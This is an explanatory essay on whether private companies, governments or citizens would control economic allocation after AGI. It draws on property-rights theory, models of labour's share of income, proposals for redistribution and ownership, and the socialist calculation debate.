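# Democratic or private control of advanced AI: who would allocate economic resources after AGI

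## What it means to control an economy run by AI

Allocation is how an economy's money, labour, machines, energy and materials are divided among different uses. In most countries, many people influence it. Companies choose what to build, banks choose whom to lend to, governments tax and spend, and households affect what gets produced through what they buy with their wages. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do, could leave these decisions to fewer people. If AI systems did most of the work in an economy, whoever controlled them might decide where most of its resources went. Economists, lawyers and political philosophers disagree about whether that power should lie with private companies, governments or institutions that answer to citizens. They disagree partly because "control" covers several powers that different people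 can hold.

Writers in this debate assume AGI but mean different things by it. Kalash, in *The Abundance Paradox*, an essay for the Canadian think tank CIGI, means machines that can perform the full range of human cognitive tasks. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, written for the research group Epoch AI, also include full robotics. The difference matters for control because an AI without capable robots can design a factory but still needs people to build it, and they can refuse.

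In late 2026, there is disagreement about how close AGI is. OpenAI said in September that its GPT-6 Astra model began an "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* judged a newer Anthropic model "almost" AGI, on a definition that leaves out physical work and dealing with other people. In mid-2026, the best AI agent matched professional quality in 16.1 per cent of cases on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a set of 240 real freelance projects (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*). US unemployment was 4.03 per cent in November (Berger, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, 2026).

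### Four powers under one name

Income rights are rights to receive the profits of an asset. Control rights are rights to decide what happens to it, including, most importantly, whatever no contract or law has settled. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) gives the example of a publisher that orders a fixed number of copies of a book. If new information then makes a second print run profitable and the contract doesn't mention one, the owner of the press decides whether to print it. Writing a contract that covers every such case would be expensive, so someone always holds the right to make the remaining decisions. Grossman and Hart call these rights residual rights of control, and they treat ownership as holding them.

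Whoever controls an economy run by AI need not be the one who receives its profits. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, point out that control and entitlement to profits often go together but do not have to. A company can get a share of another's profits by contract, and needs to buy the other company only if it wants to run its assets. Trusts have separated control from benefit for centuries. Grey, in *The Disintegration of Property*, gives the example of a landowner who puts land in trust, so that a trustee manages it for someone else's benefit. He finds it almost meaningless to ask which of the two owns the land once we can say what each may legally do. He also notes that the original owner could have left the land idle on a whim, but nobody can after the transfer.

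The state's authority to tax and regulate affects both income rights and control rights. Grossman and Hart concede that ownership is never absolute, since lenders may have a veto over the sale of a machine and governments can take rights away. Some philosophers hold that taxes and rules infringe rights that owners already have. Weithman (1995), reviewing the philosopher John Christman's theory of ownership, sets out the rival view that a tax specifies what the income right was in the first place. He extends this view to control, so that a ban on carelessly dumping chemicals on one's own land helps define the right to use the land. On either view, a government can tax and regulate firms that do business in its territory, while a shareholder, as Trammell and Ho note, collects dividends wherever the company moves.

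Operational control is the power to decide what the AI systems are instructed to do. In a company staffed by people, employees share this power, because thousands of them interpret their orders and a few refuse. A company staffed by AI could run on a short document written by a handful of engineers. Like a contract, the document will have gaps. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) applies the concept of residual control rights to this problem. A user cannot specify in advance what counts as safe in every situation, so somebody must have the right to make the decisions that the instructions leave open. The paper proposes that AI agents make the fast, local and routine decisions, and that humans keep control of long-term strategy, value judgements and anything with serious or irreversible safety risks. This division does not settle which humans would decide. *Delegation Rights* (2026)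 identifies a related gap for customers. A person who lets an AI agent act through her account on a platform remains the account holder, but the platform may decide what the agent can do there, and therefore how useful the account is to her.

### One company, three decisions

Suppose a company called Harrow has AI systems that run factories, warehouses and power plants in a country of 50 million people. Real AI companies have odder structures, but this example is enough to distinguish the four powers. Citizens hold non-voting shares that entitle them to half of any profit the company pays out. The founder has 60 per cent of the votes and a tenth of the profits, and outside investors have the rest of both. A regulator can block any product from sale. A team of twelve engineers writes the instructions that Harrow's AI systems follow.

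Harrow earns $100 billion in a year. Its board, which the founder elects, pays out $20 billion in dividends and reinvests the rest. Citizens receive $10 billion, or $200 each. If the board had paid out everything, each would have received $1,000. The reinvested money may make their shares worth more later, if the founder invests it well, but citizens are entitled only to a fixed fraction of whatever dividend the board sets. Investors face the same risk, as Hart (2017) describes in his Nobel lecture in economics, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*. A manager can reinvest profits instead of paying dividends, or pay herself a large salary, so a promised share of the profits may not be enough to protect the investor. Voting rights are one protection, but Harrow's citizens have no votes in the company. They could still elect a parliament that taxes retained profits, but they would be using the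 state's authority and not their shares.

The founder also has formal control over whether Harrow builds a new factory, because shareholders delegate control to the board and the founder commands a majority of their votes. The regulator can make a factory pointless by blocking what it would produce, but cannot order Harrow to build one. However, the board chooses from a list of sites drawn up by an AI system, which was instructed to rank them by their return over five years. The list might contain different towns if the system had used thirty years instead. If nobody on the board has read that instruction, the engineers who wrote it may have had more influence on the factory than the people who voted for it.

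The founder can fire the engineers, but the strength of that threat depends on whether anyone else could do their job. Hart gives the example of a power plant owner who buys the coal mine next door to choose the kind of coal the plant gets. The new owner can give the mine's manager orders if she is replaceable, but if she is indispensable, she can demand a huge raise for following them, and the purchase has achieved little. Twelve engineers who alone understood Harrow's systems would be in the same position as the indispensable manager. AGI might weaken their position, since an AI able to do nearly all cognitive work could presumably write instructions too, although somebody would still have to check what it wrote.

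Then an AI system declines a customer's order because of the engineers' instructions, probably without anyone at Harrow hearing of it. The founder could reverse the refusal, but the regulator could not, because its power to block products doesn't let it compel a sale. Parliament would have to pass a law for that.

AI companies already make choices of this kind. OpenAI limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions and reserves the one with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards mainly for organisations that pass its verification programmes, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The US government restricted access to an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5, before evaluators had finished testing it on the freelance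 projects, The Decoder reports.

Harrow's citizens receive the largest share of its payouts but make none of these decisions. Giving them votes would help, though perhaps less than expected. Trammell and Ho, who rank redistribution schemes by how much control over capital each gives citizens, warn that control has more than one dimension. A democratically run state investment fund that votes a large block of shares might steer companies more than millions of citizens who each vote a small holding. Trammell and Ho also imagine shares that let a minority veto certain changes in company policy. With such shares, Harrow's citizens could stop some of the founder's plans but not propose their own.

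### Public ownership and democratic control

Public ownership and democratic control can each exist without the other. Public ownership means that a state or public body owns enterprises in whole or in part. Democratic control means that the people subject to a decision make it themselves or can hold the decision-makers to account by changing the decision or replacing them.

A dictatorship could own every share of its national AI company. The ruler would appoint the managers, the managers would instruct the AI systems, and the profits would pay for whatever the ruler likes. Citizens could not reverse an order or remove the person who gave it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socialism* classes a state-run economy without democratic control as "statism" rather than socialism. Current Affairs' *Ownership & Control* (2019), written from a socialist perspective, argues that government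 control is pointless unless it empowers the population as a whole.

In a democracy, private investors could own the whole AI company while the law required it to serve every customer on equal terms, publish the instructions its AI systems follow and seek approval for large investments. Voters could tighten or relax these requirements through the next election. They would own no part of the company, but they would have far more say over it than the dictator's subjects have over theirs.

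Hart, drawing on work on prisons with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, suggests that law can only partly replace ownership. American governments' contracts with private prison companies cover food, hygiene, health care, work and education in detail, but leave large gaps about guards' use of force and the quality of staff. A company can therefore save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards without breaching its contract, whereas a government that owns the prison can forbid its warden to do so. Hart cites some evidence of more violence in private prisons. He also thinks that private operators have stronger incentives to find useful savings and better rehabilitation programmes, and he would leave rubbish collection to private companies. Applied to AI, the argument implies that even strict law governs mainly what lawmakers foresaw and leaves the rest to the owner, which would probably be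 a lot if AGI changed the economy quickly.

However, Hart assumes that the government acts on behalf of society, which is not true of the dictatorship. There, public ownership only gives the leftover decisions to someone whom citizens cannot remove.

### Between a public plan and private markets

At one extreme of the debate, a publicly governed AI directs resources itself. Citizens or their representatives set its aims, and it works out which factories get steel and electricity. This would be a form of central planning, in which one authority allocates resources by instruction instead of many buyers and sellers doing so by responding to prices. At the other extreme, private companies own the AI systems and direct resources through markets. They invest where they expect a profit, and the public influences them through what it buys and the laws it passes.

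Each pole combines a position on who owns the means of production with a position on how resources are allocated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists private ownership of the means of production and allocation by markets as separate features of capitalism. Socialism, on its definition, replaces private ownership with social, democratic control, but socialists disagree about how much of the market to keep. Publicly owned AI companies could therefore compete for customers much as private ones do. Private ownership without internal markets gets less attention but is at least as relevant here. Inside Harrow, an AI system directly assigns the next thousand robots to a warehouse, without a market. If Harrow grew until it ran most of the economy, its internal scheduling would amount to central planning under private ownership.

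Who allocates resources is a separate question from who pays people once their labour earns little. A state could pay everyone generously while companies made every investment decision, or it could plan every investment itself and pay people very little. Kalash contrasts states that share out AI wealth, through cash payments to everyone or public funds, with companies that pay stipends to their users and so become private welfare institutions. He warns that in the corporate version, citizenship would matter less than membership of a platform.

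Kalash expects a mixture in which AGI is privately built and publicly regulated, as energy and telecommunications are, because most states lack the technical capacity to build such systems and companies lack the legitimacy to govern them. Both weaknesses might be temporary. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) describes one version of this mixture. The public would hold small stakes in AI companies through a fund separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, and the fund's voting rights would be capped or suspended. Citizens would then be in roughly the same position as Harrow's citizens. Kalash regards the voting limits as a safeguard, since a state that is shareholder, customer and regulator at once might be lenient with a company it partly owns, but someone mainly concerned with where factories are built would consider those limits a defect.

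## Why owning capital would matter more if labour were worth little

Most people live on their wages and own little capital, which many writers on AGI think would leave them exposed if AI could do their work. Wages would shrink as a share of total income, and the owners of machines would receive most of the rest. People whose labour nobody needed could no longer win concessions by refusing to work, and governments that no longer relied on taxes on wages would have less reason to look after them. The state might still pay everyone an income, but whoever ran it could stop the payments with little harm to themselves. On this argument, citizens would be safer if they controlled some of the capital. The early steps of the argument are economic and can be followed with a small model, but the later steps are political, and the evidence for them is more mixed.

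### From 60 per cent of income to 10 per cent

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes economic history with three production functions, formulas for how much an economy can make from its inputs. Before industrialisation, output was Y = A·F(T, L), where A is technology, T is land and L is labour. Land was scarce, and the population grew until an extra worker could barely feed himself. With industrialisation, the formula became Y = A·F(K, L). Capital, K, could grow faster than the number of workers, so labour became the bottleneck, and output and wages rose about twentyfold in rich countries. Korinek assumes that capable robots would soon follow AGI. The formula would then be Y = A·F(K, L + M), where M is the work that machines do, and a machine would add to the supply of labour just as another person would. Companies could keep building machines for as long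 as they cost less than workers, so workers would stop being scarce.

Suppose 60 per cent of an economy's income pays for work and 40 per cent goes to the owners of buildings and equipment. At first people do all the work, so wages are 60 per cent of income. Then companies build AI systems and robots that do five times as much work as the human workforce. People now do a sixth of the work, so if the 60:40 split holds, they receive a sixth of the 60 per cent, which is 10 per cent of income. The owners of the new machines receive 50 per cent, and the owners of the buildings and other equipment still receive 40 per cent.

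Whether workers become poorer depends on how much other capital grows and whether technology improves. If nobody adds any buildings or other equipment, output rises to about 293 and workers receive about 29, roughly half of what they had. If the other capital also grows sixfold, output reaches 600 and workers still receive 60. If technology improved as well, workers would be richer than before, though their share of total income would still be a tenth.

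The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms switch between two inputs. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 20 per cent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labour's share of income whenever the elasticity between labour and AI is above 1. It lowers wages only above a higher threshold, 2.5 in the example economy. Korinek's plus sign assumes that the elasticity is infinite. With the baseline numbers in *Automation and Aging*, AI raises wages while lowering labour's share. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) also finds that wages and labour's share can move in opposite directions, but only in a competitive economy. If labour's share fell because a few companies had gained market power, wages would fall too.

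### Whether people remain a bottleneck

In the past, capital has mostly needed labour to be productive. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives the example that a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As the rich accumulated more tools, the return on each tool fell and wages rose. Capital's share of income in developed countries therefore stayed between 20 and 40 per cent, although it has recently reached 44 per cent in American business outside farming. The essay cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Trammell and Patel expect this to change once robots can use tools in place of workers.

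Early data on chatbots show little sign of the change. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) cites a study that found rapid adoption but small effects on earnings and recorded hours. But this is a weak test of the argument, because a chatbot that does part of a job leaves a person as the bottleneck for the rest.

Korinek summarises four scenarios that he modelled with the economist Donghyun Suh, in which AI learns to do simple tasks first and complex ones later. If there are always harder tasks left for people, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages keep rising. If human tasks have a maximum complexity and AI reaches it within 20 years, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, while output growth settles at 18 per cent a year. If AI reaches that maximum in five years, wages start to collapse in the third year. In the fourth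 scenario, a burst of automation, perhaps of office work, still leaves people an endless range of tasks. Wages collapse, but recover once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

Even a temporary collapse in the value of labour could do political damage. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, notes that German unemployment was just over 30 per cent in the year Hitler took power, and that trust in political institutions fell in Portugal, Greece and Spain as unemployment rose after the eurozone crisis. Both episodes had other causes too.

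People might always do some kinds of work. Korinek suggests therapy, sport and religious services, because customers may care that a person provides them. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that this would not preserve labour's share of income. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which could stay at a fixed level without limiting growth. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while arts and crafts are probably supplementary. In his model, AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people, but they would earn no more than it would cost to have computers do it.

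Wages in this model stay positive and are higher on average than before AGI, but they stop growing with the economy. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, and that all the world's computers can now perform about 10^21 and might one day reach 10^54. Even on the higher estimate, eight billion brains together perform less than 10^28. Labour would keep a large share of income only if people remained necessary for something the economy cannot grow without. Some customers' preference for a human therapist would not be enough, nor would the fact that people are still relatively better at some tasks than at others. Korinek remarks that horses kept their comparative advantage after the combustion engine arrived but lost most of their economic value.

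Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise a great deal but doubts that it would approach 100 per cent. Unless machines replaced people perfectly in every task, a share that high would require capital to keep growing forever, and people will keep saving only if the next machine earns enough. Rapid progress makes this harder because it makes older machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want a 3 per cent return, a new machine must earn 33 per cent of its price a year, however many machines already exist. If new machines earn less than that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 per cent.

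This is a good objection to forecasts that wages will become negligible. It weakens the argument about power less, because workers' power depends on whether production would stop without them, and their share of income is only a rough guide to that. Harrow's twelve engineers, the only people who understood its systems, would earn a tiny fraction of the country's income but could still bring the company to a halt. A million cleaners would lack that power if robots could replace them in a week, even if their wages were decent.

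The shift towards capital would also matter more because capital is unequally owned. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The richest 1 per cent hold 54 per cent of the public shares that American households own, and the poorer half hold 1 per cent. About half of the poorer half's wealth is housing, which is of little use for building robots. Most people may also be unable to invest in the fastest-growing companies, which often stay private and accept only large investors. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. In the example economy, most of the 90 per cent that went to capital would therefore go to a small minority.

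### The power to refuse

Work gives people an income, and it also gives them bargaining power because they can withhold it. Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract that stops studios from treating AI-generated text as source material. American dockworkers demanded a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries. They didn't get it, but according to Dorrell they won protection against fully automated equipment. Both groups had leverage because their employers needed them back, whereas a studio whose AI could write the scripts would have had no reason to settle.

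The same power may have helped to spread democracy. Trammell and Ho describe the theory that industrialisation brought workers together in cities and made it worthwhile to teach them to read, and that both changes helped them organise and strike for the vote. If this theory is right, democracy depends partly on conditions that AGI would remove.

Governments also need workers for tax revenue. Dorrell puts taxes on employment at just over 67 per cent of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46 per cent in the United Kingdom. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that this dependence explains much of what states do for their people. Schools, roads and reliable courts make citizens more productive, and productive citizens pay more tax. Companies pay high salaries because they compete for skilled staff. If governments and companies drew their revenue from AI instead,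 this spending would no longer pay for itself. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies.

Drago and Laine give the Democratic Republic of Congo as an example. It has more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet about 73.5 per cent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This is weak evidence for their mechanism, because minerals still in the ground don't free a government from needing taxpayers, and the World Bank, which they quote, blames decades of conflict, instability and authoritarian rule.

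Their comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea, taken from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, is more informative. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had one autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept the money, and infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. So rulers with resource wealth can neglect their people, but they don't have to. Eibl and Hertog think such rulers mainly want to stay in power and set policy according to the threats they see. That is not very reassuring about AGI, since a ruler with robot soldiers would have less to fear from the population.

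Norway is the standard counterexample. It put its oil money into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests money and spends or distributes the returns. In 2025 the fund held more than $300,000 for every Norwegian. Steinar Holden, an economist who has advised Norway's finance ministry, cautions against expecting other countries to copy this. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and an effective civil service. Drago and Laine also cite research that found most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

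This is encouraging for established democracies, which would also enter the AGI era with elections and working courts. However, oil provides only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue, and the government still needs people to work, pay tax, and staff its offices and army. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can share out a windfall, but not whether democracy would survive if the state no longer needed its workers.

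### Pensioners and the limits of the argument

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people whose labour is worth little can't count on support. Trammell and Ho observe that essentially every developed country makes large payments to the old, the disabled and the destitute. Few of these people could hurt the economy by going on strike, yet the payments have lasted for generations.

Working taxpayers and voters sustain pensions and disability benefits. A forty-year-old who pays for pensions expects to draw one later, and might have to support her own parents if the state didn't. Anyone can become disabled. These taxpayers are numerous, and the government needs their work. After AGI, most of the money would come from owners of machines, few of whom would expect to need such payments.

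This reply explains why today's payments are stable, but it doesn't show that later ones would fail. Pensioners get their way by voting, not by threatening to stop work, and citizens without jobs could vote too. Trammell and Patel think that redistribution would become easier as long as democracy lasted, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work and because voters resent inherited wealth more than high salaries. Redistribution would also be affordable. In the example economy where output rose to 293 and wages fell to 29, topping workers back up to 60 would cost the owners 31 of their 264, leaving them with 233, compared with 40 before.

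The disagreement is about whether elections would still give citizens control of the state once they had little else to bargain with. Someone who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people could slowly lose influence to AI, argues in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay that elections would not. On this view, people control the state partly because they staff it, serve in its army and could revolt, and AI would weaken all three sources of control at about the same time as it lowered labour's share of income. The example of today's pensioners doesn't settle the question, because they live among millions of workers whom the state still needs. A minority could be safe without bargaining power even if a whole population would not be.

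### Five degrees of control

If payments might be insecure, it matters what would have to happen for them to stop. Trammell and Ho rank five arrangements, starting with the one that gives citizens almost no control over capital.

Under pure philanthropy, the owners of robots give away some of their income because they value one another's cooperation and have come to expect one another to give. Citizens have no claim to the money. The payments could end if the owners quarrelled or reached a new understanding, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this arrangement.

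A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment from the state to everyone. Citizens have a legal claim to it and can vote for the people who set it. However, a government can repeal the law, and to fund the payments it has to tax companies that may be able to leave. Trammell and Patel expect leaving to become easier. Suppose an investor has equal holdings in two countries and responds to a tax rise in one by sending all new investment to the other. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, it takes about a decade until he has twice as much in the low-tax country. If it earns 100 per cent, it takes a year.

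A sovereign wealth fund would still collect dividends from a company that left the country, but it offers citizens less protection from the government that controls it. That government could keep the dividends, much as Equatorial Guinea's rulers kept the oil money, and citizens would have no shares of their own to defend in court.

Universal basic capital (UBC) would give each citizen income-earning assets, such as shares in an index fund or in AI companies. To stop this income, a government would have to take property from millions of named owners, which is harder to do quietly than cutting a benefit. Owners would still depend on courts to enforce their ownership and, as at Harrow, on boards choosing to pay dividends.

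At the far end of the ranking, each citizen owns actual equipment, fitted with what Trammell and Ho call a kill switch, which lets her direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. Kill switches are meant to restore the power workers lose when nobody needs their labour. People could switch off capital as strikers now withdraw their work, without asking a court or a parliament. An owner who did so would lose income, as a striker loses wages, and many others would have to join her for the shutdown to have a noticeable effect.

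Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that putting destruction mechanisms into critical infrastructure would carry immense risks. They include it to show how far tangible control could go. Trammell and Patel offer a related defence of democracy, arguing that people can have power because they can destroy things, as well as because production needs them. They give engineered viruses as an example of destructive power that may become widespread. The commenter replies that bioweapons threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. That objection doesn't apply to kill switches, which would hit the machines directly. But the commenter's other warning, that a state would treat a population able to do such damage as a liability, applies to kill switches too. A government strong enough to ignore its citizens would have every reason to remove the switches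 first.

### Cash or shares

Even someone who wants citizens to own capital might prefer that the state give them cash. Citizens could use it to buy voting shares, bonds or a family farm, or they could spend it all and trust that the next payment will arrive. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might give them capital instead.

People might save too little or invest badly because they grew up when they could always earn more. These mistakes would be much more serious without wages. Someone who squanders an inheritance today can go back to work, but Trammell and Patel think a family that spent its capital in an automated economy could almost never recover. The state could forbid people to sell their shares, but that would reduce their control over their capital, and they were given the capital so that they would have that control.

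One person's ownership of capital might also protect other people. If a few people controlled most of an economy's machines, they could use them to gain political influence over everyone else. A citizen who sells her shares to a billionaire bears only a small part of that harm, so she may accept a price too low to make up for the harm to others. Trammell and Ho compare this to the American founders' belief that widespread gun ownership protected gun owners' neighbours.

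The last reason, cost, favours a sovereign wealth fund over millions of separate accounts. Large investors can get into private companies that small ones can't, and a state fund could invest for everyone at once and coordinate shareholder votes. But the worry about concentrated power is a reason against such a fund. If power were not a concern, Trammell and Patel would see little reason to keep private property in an automated economy at all. The state could own all the capital, invest it on a large scale and share the proceeds equally.

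Either scheme needs funding, and Albrecht thinks taxing capital to pay for it would hurt the people it was meant to help. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they respond to a tax by saving less, so companies build fewer machines and wages fall. Dorrell cites a study by economists at the International Monetary Fund in which a 15 per cent tax on capital income in the United Kingdom reduced total household income by more than twice what the tax raised. Trammell and Patel accept that such taxes would slow growth but would impose them anyway to limit inequality. Albrecht's objection is strongest during the transition, while most people still live on wages. It would matter less in an economy where wages were 10 per cent of income, since most people would then depend more on the payments than on their wages.

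Owning capital might not keep people secure for long either. The commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay expects rapid change to create new kinds of capital, and AI systems to spot them before human investors do, until the human share of capital falls towards zero. If citizens received shares in today's leading companies, firms founded later could own most of the economy twenty years from now. To maintain citizens' share, a UBC scheme would have to keep acquiring stakes in new companies, and someone would have to choose which ones.

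## Whether AI could replace markets in allocating resources

Markets now help make millions of allocation decisions through prices, including which new companies a public fund should buy into. If AI could make all of these decisions well, an economy might not need markets. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether a planner could allocate resources without markets, in a dispute known as the socialist calculation debate. AI weakens the objection that a planner couldn't collect and process enough information. It does less to answer the objections that people hide what they know and that much of what a planner would need to know doesn't exist until people face a choice. AI would also make central control easier for both large companies and governments.

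### Prices without owners

The debate began with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), in which the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises imagined a state that owned every factory, mine and machine. People could still trade consumer goods, so a beer drinker might swap his ration of soft drinks for a teetotaller's beer. These trades would produce prices that showed planners what people wanted. But nobody would buy or sell steel mills, so they would have no price.

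Mises thought this would leave planners unable to choose between ways of making things. Suppose a new railway takes 10,000 tonnes of steel and two million hours of work to build, and saves 50,000 tonnes of coal a year. Whether it is worth building depends on how badly the rest of the economy needs steel, workers and coal, and planners without prices have no common unit in which to compare them. They could order the railway anyway, but they would be guessing. Mises also considered letting state enterprises charge one another, so that a coal syndicate sold to an iron syndicate. He held that no real price could form unless each syndicate owned what it used, and then the economy would no longer be socialist.

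The Polish economist Oskar Lange disagreed in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936). He argued that somebody had to adjust prices, but that it didn't have to be an owner. A planning board would announce prices for machines and materials, and state managers would take them as given when working out the cheapest way to produce. If managers ordered more steel than the mills could supply, the board would raise the price of steel. If steel piled up, the board would lower it. By trial and error, prices would approach the level at which supply matched demand.

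Lerner (1936), in *A Note on Socialist Economics*, supported planning but thought Lange had copied competitive markets too closely. Lange wanted each industry to produce the amount at which price equals average cost. Suppose a power station with spare capacity has an average cost of 10 pence per unit but could make one more unit for 4 pence, and a factory would pay 6 pence for that unit. Under Lange's rule the factory doesn't get the power, even though it would pay more than the extra unit costs to make. Lerner wanted managers to keep expanding as long as the price covered the cost of the next unit, even if the station lost money overall. A private owner would not do that without a subsidy, so in this case a planner could in principle allocate resources better than the market. AI has similar costs, since training a model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap.

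### What the planner would need to know

Lange's board needs only to watch for shortages and surpluses. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek thought that most of the knowledge an economy depends on would never reach such a board. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the example of a shipper who earns his living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Other people know of an idle machine, or of surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, and statistics omit it because they combine items that differ in location or quality. Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot".

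That person's decisions still have to fit with the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought people could learn enough from prices to make them fit. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises. Users economise on tin and buy more substitutes, and hardly any of them need to know why the price rose. Later writers also emphasised tacit knowledge, which people can use but struggle to put into words, such as a cook's sense of when dough is ready.

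Hayek thought that even a planner would need something like prices. A single mind with all the data would still have to attach a number to each scarce resource and adjust the numbers as conditions changed. An AI planner would probably do the same. The disagreement is over whether those numbers could guide allocation well if they came from reports and estimates rather than from trades in which people give something up.

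In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange argued that computers had made his reply to Hayek much simpler. He said he would now put the equations for supply and demand into a computer and have the answer in less than a second. He described the market as an old, slow computing device that overshoots and causes business cycles, and said its price changes make some people poorer. He admitted that some economies might be too complex for any computer. But somebody has to fill in the equations before a computer can solve them, and Hayek's objection was mainly about that step.

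### Two cafés and a headquarters

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) assume, like Grossman and Hart, that ownership matters because contracts leave gaps. AI might help to fill these gaps, and their paper models when this would make central ownership efficient.

One example is a café chain with two local managers and a headquarters. The three parties first agree whether the managers will own their cafés or the headquarters will own both. Each party then decides how much effort to invest, for instance in learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this effort, and whoever makes it bears the whole cost. Finally, the three parties share the money the cafés earn.

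They share it according to the Shapley value. This rule imagines the parties joining the business one at a time, in every possible order, and pays each party the average of what it adds when it joins. Three parties can join in six orders. A manager joins last in two of them, and in one she joins when only the headquarters is there. In the other three the headquarters hasn't arrived yet. The model assumes that the managers can't cooperate without it, so she adds only what she could produce alone. Her reward for a little more effort is therefore:

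- a third of what the effort adds when all three work together,
- a sixth of what it adds when she works with only the headquarters, and
- half of what it adds when she works alone.

Two numbers determine which kind of ownership rewards her more. The coordination multiplier, λ, is what her effort adds when the headquarters can direct both cafés together, divided by what it adds when the headquarters can direct only hers, and is at least 1. The local autonomy parameter, α, is what her effort adds when she runs her café alone, divided by what it adds when she runs it with the headquarters, and lies between 0 and 1.

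Let v be what her extra effort adds when she works with the headquarters and only her own café is available. If she owns the café, the last two parts of her reward come to v/6 + αv/2. If the headquarters owns both cafés, she can produce nothing alone, but her work with the headquarters benefits from coordination, so the same two parts come to λv/6. The first part is equal in both cases. Central ownership gives her the larger reward if

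λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α.

The headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so above this threshold all three parties invest more. This raises the total surplus because each party was investing too little, as it supplied all of its own effort but received only part of the gain.

Suppose α is 0.2, so the threshold is 1.6, and v is $60. A manager who owns her café gets $10 + $6 = $16 from these two parts. If the headquarters owns it, she gets $10 times λ, which is $20 if λ is 2 but only $13 if λ is 1.3. Central ownership might still be better overall when λ is 1.3, if the headquarters' own effort is valuable enough, so a λ above the threshold is sufficient but not necessary.

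Now suppose that only the manager can hold her knowledge of the neighbourhood, and that her café is worthless without it. The headquarters can own both cafés, but when it works with only one manager it can't use the other's café, so it has nothing to coordinate. The manager now gets $10 under central ownership, however large λ is, but still gets $16 if she owns the café. The headquarters has the same incentive either way, since it can't run a café without a manager. The managers should therefore own the cafés, as Hayek concluded.

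If AI can record what the managers know, the headquarters can acquire the knowledge along with the cafés, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think this is already happening. Once, only a shopkeeper might have known that a customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn it from sales data.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N similar managers and a headquarters that can process information from only K of their cafés. Central ownership is then worthwhile if λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, the threshold is about 12 if the headquarters can handle ten cafés, 2.4 if it can handle fifty, and 1.2 if it can handle all of them. By raising K, AI makes central ownership worthwhile at much lower values of λ.

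The model shows the direction of AI's effect but not its size, because it doesn't include values of λ and α for any real industry. It may also understate the effect after AGI, because its managers are people who need a reason to learn about their neighbourhoods, whereas an AI system could perhaps study a neighbourhood just as hard without owning anything there.

### Larger firms and smaller ones

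Companies were using computers to move decisions to headquarters long before modern AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies had software that prescribed when each shop should mix dough, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said the managers' job was to carry out the plan, not make one. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked.

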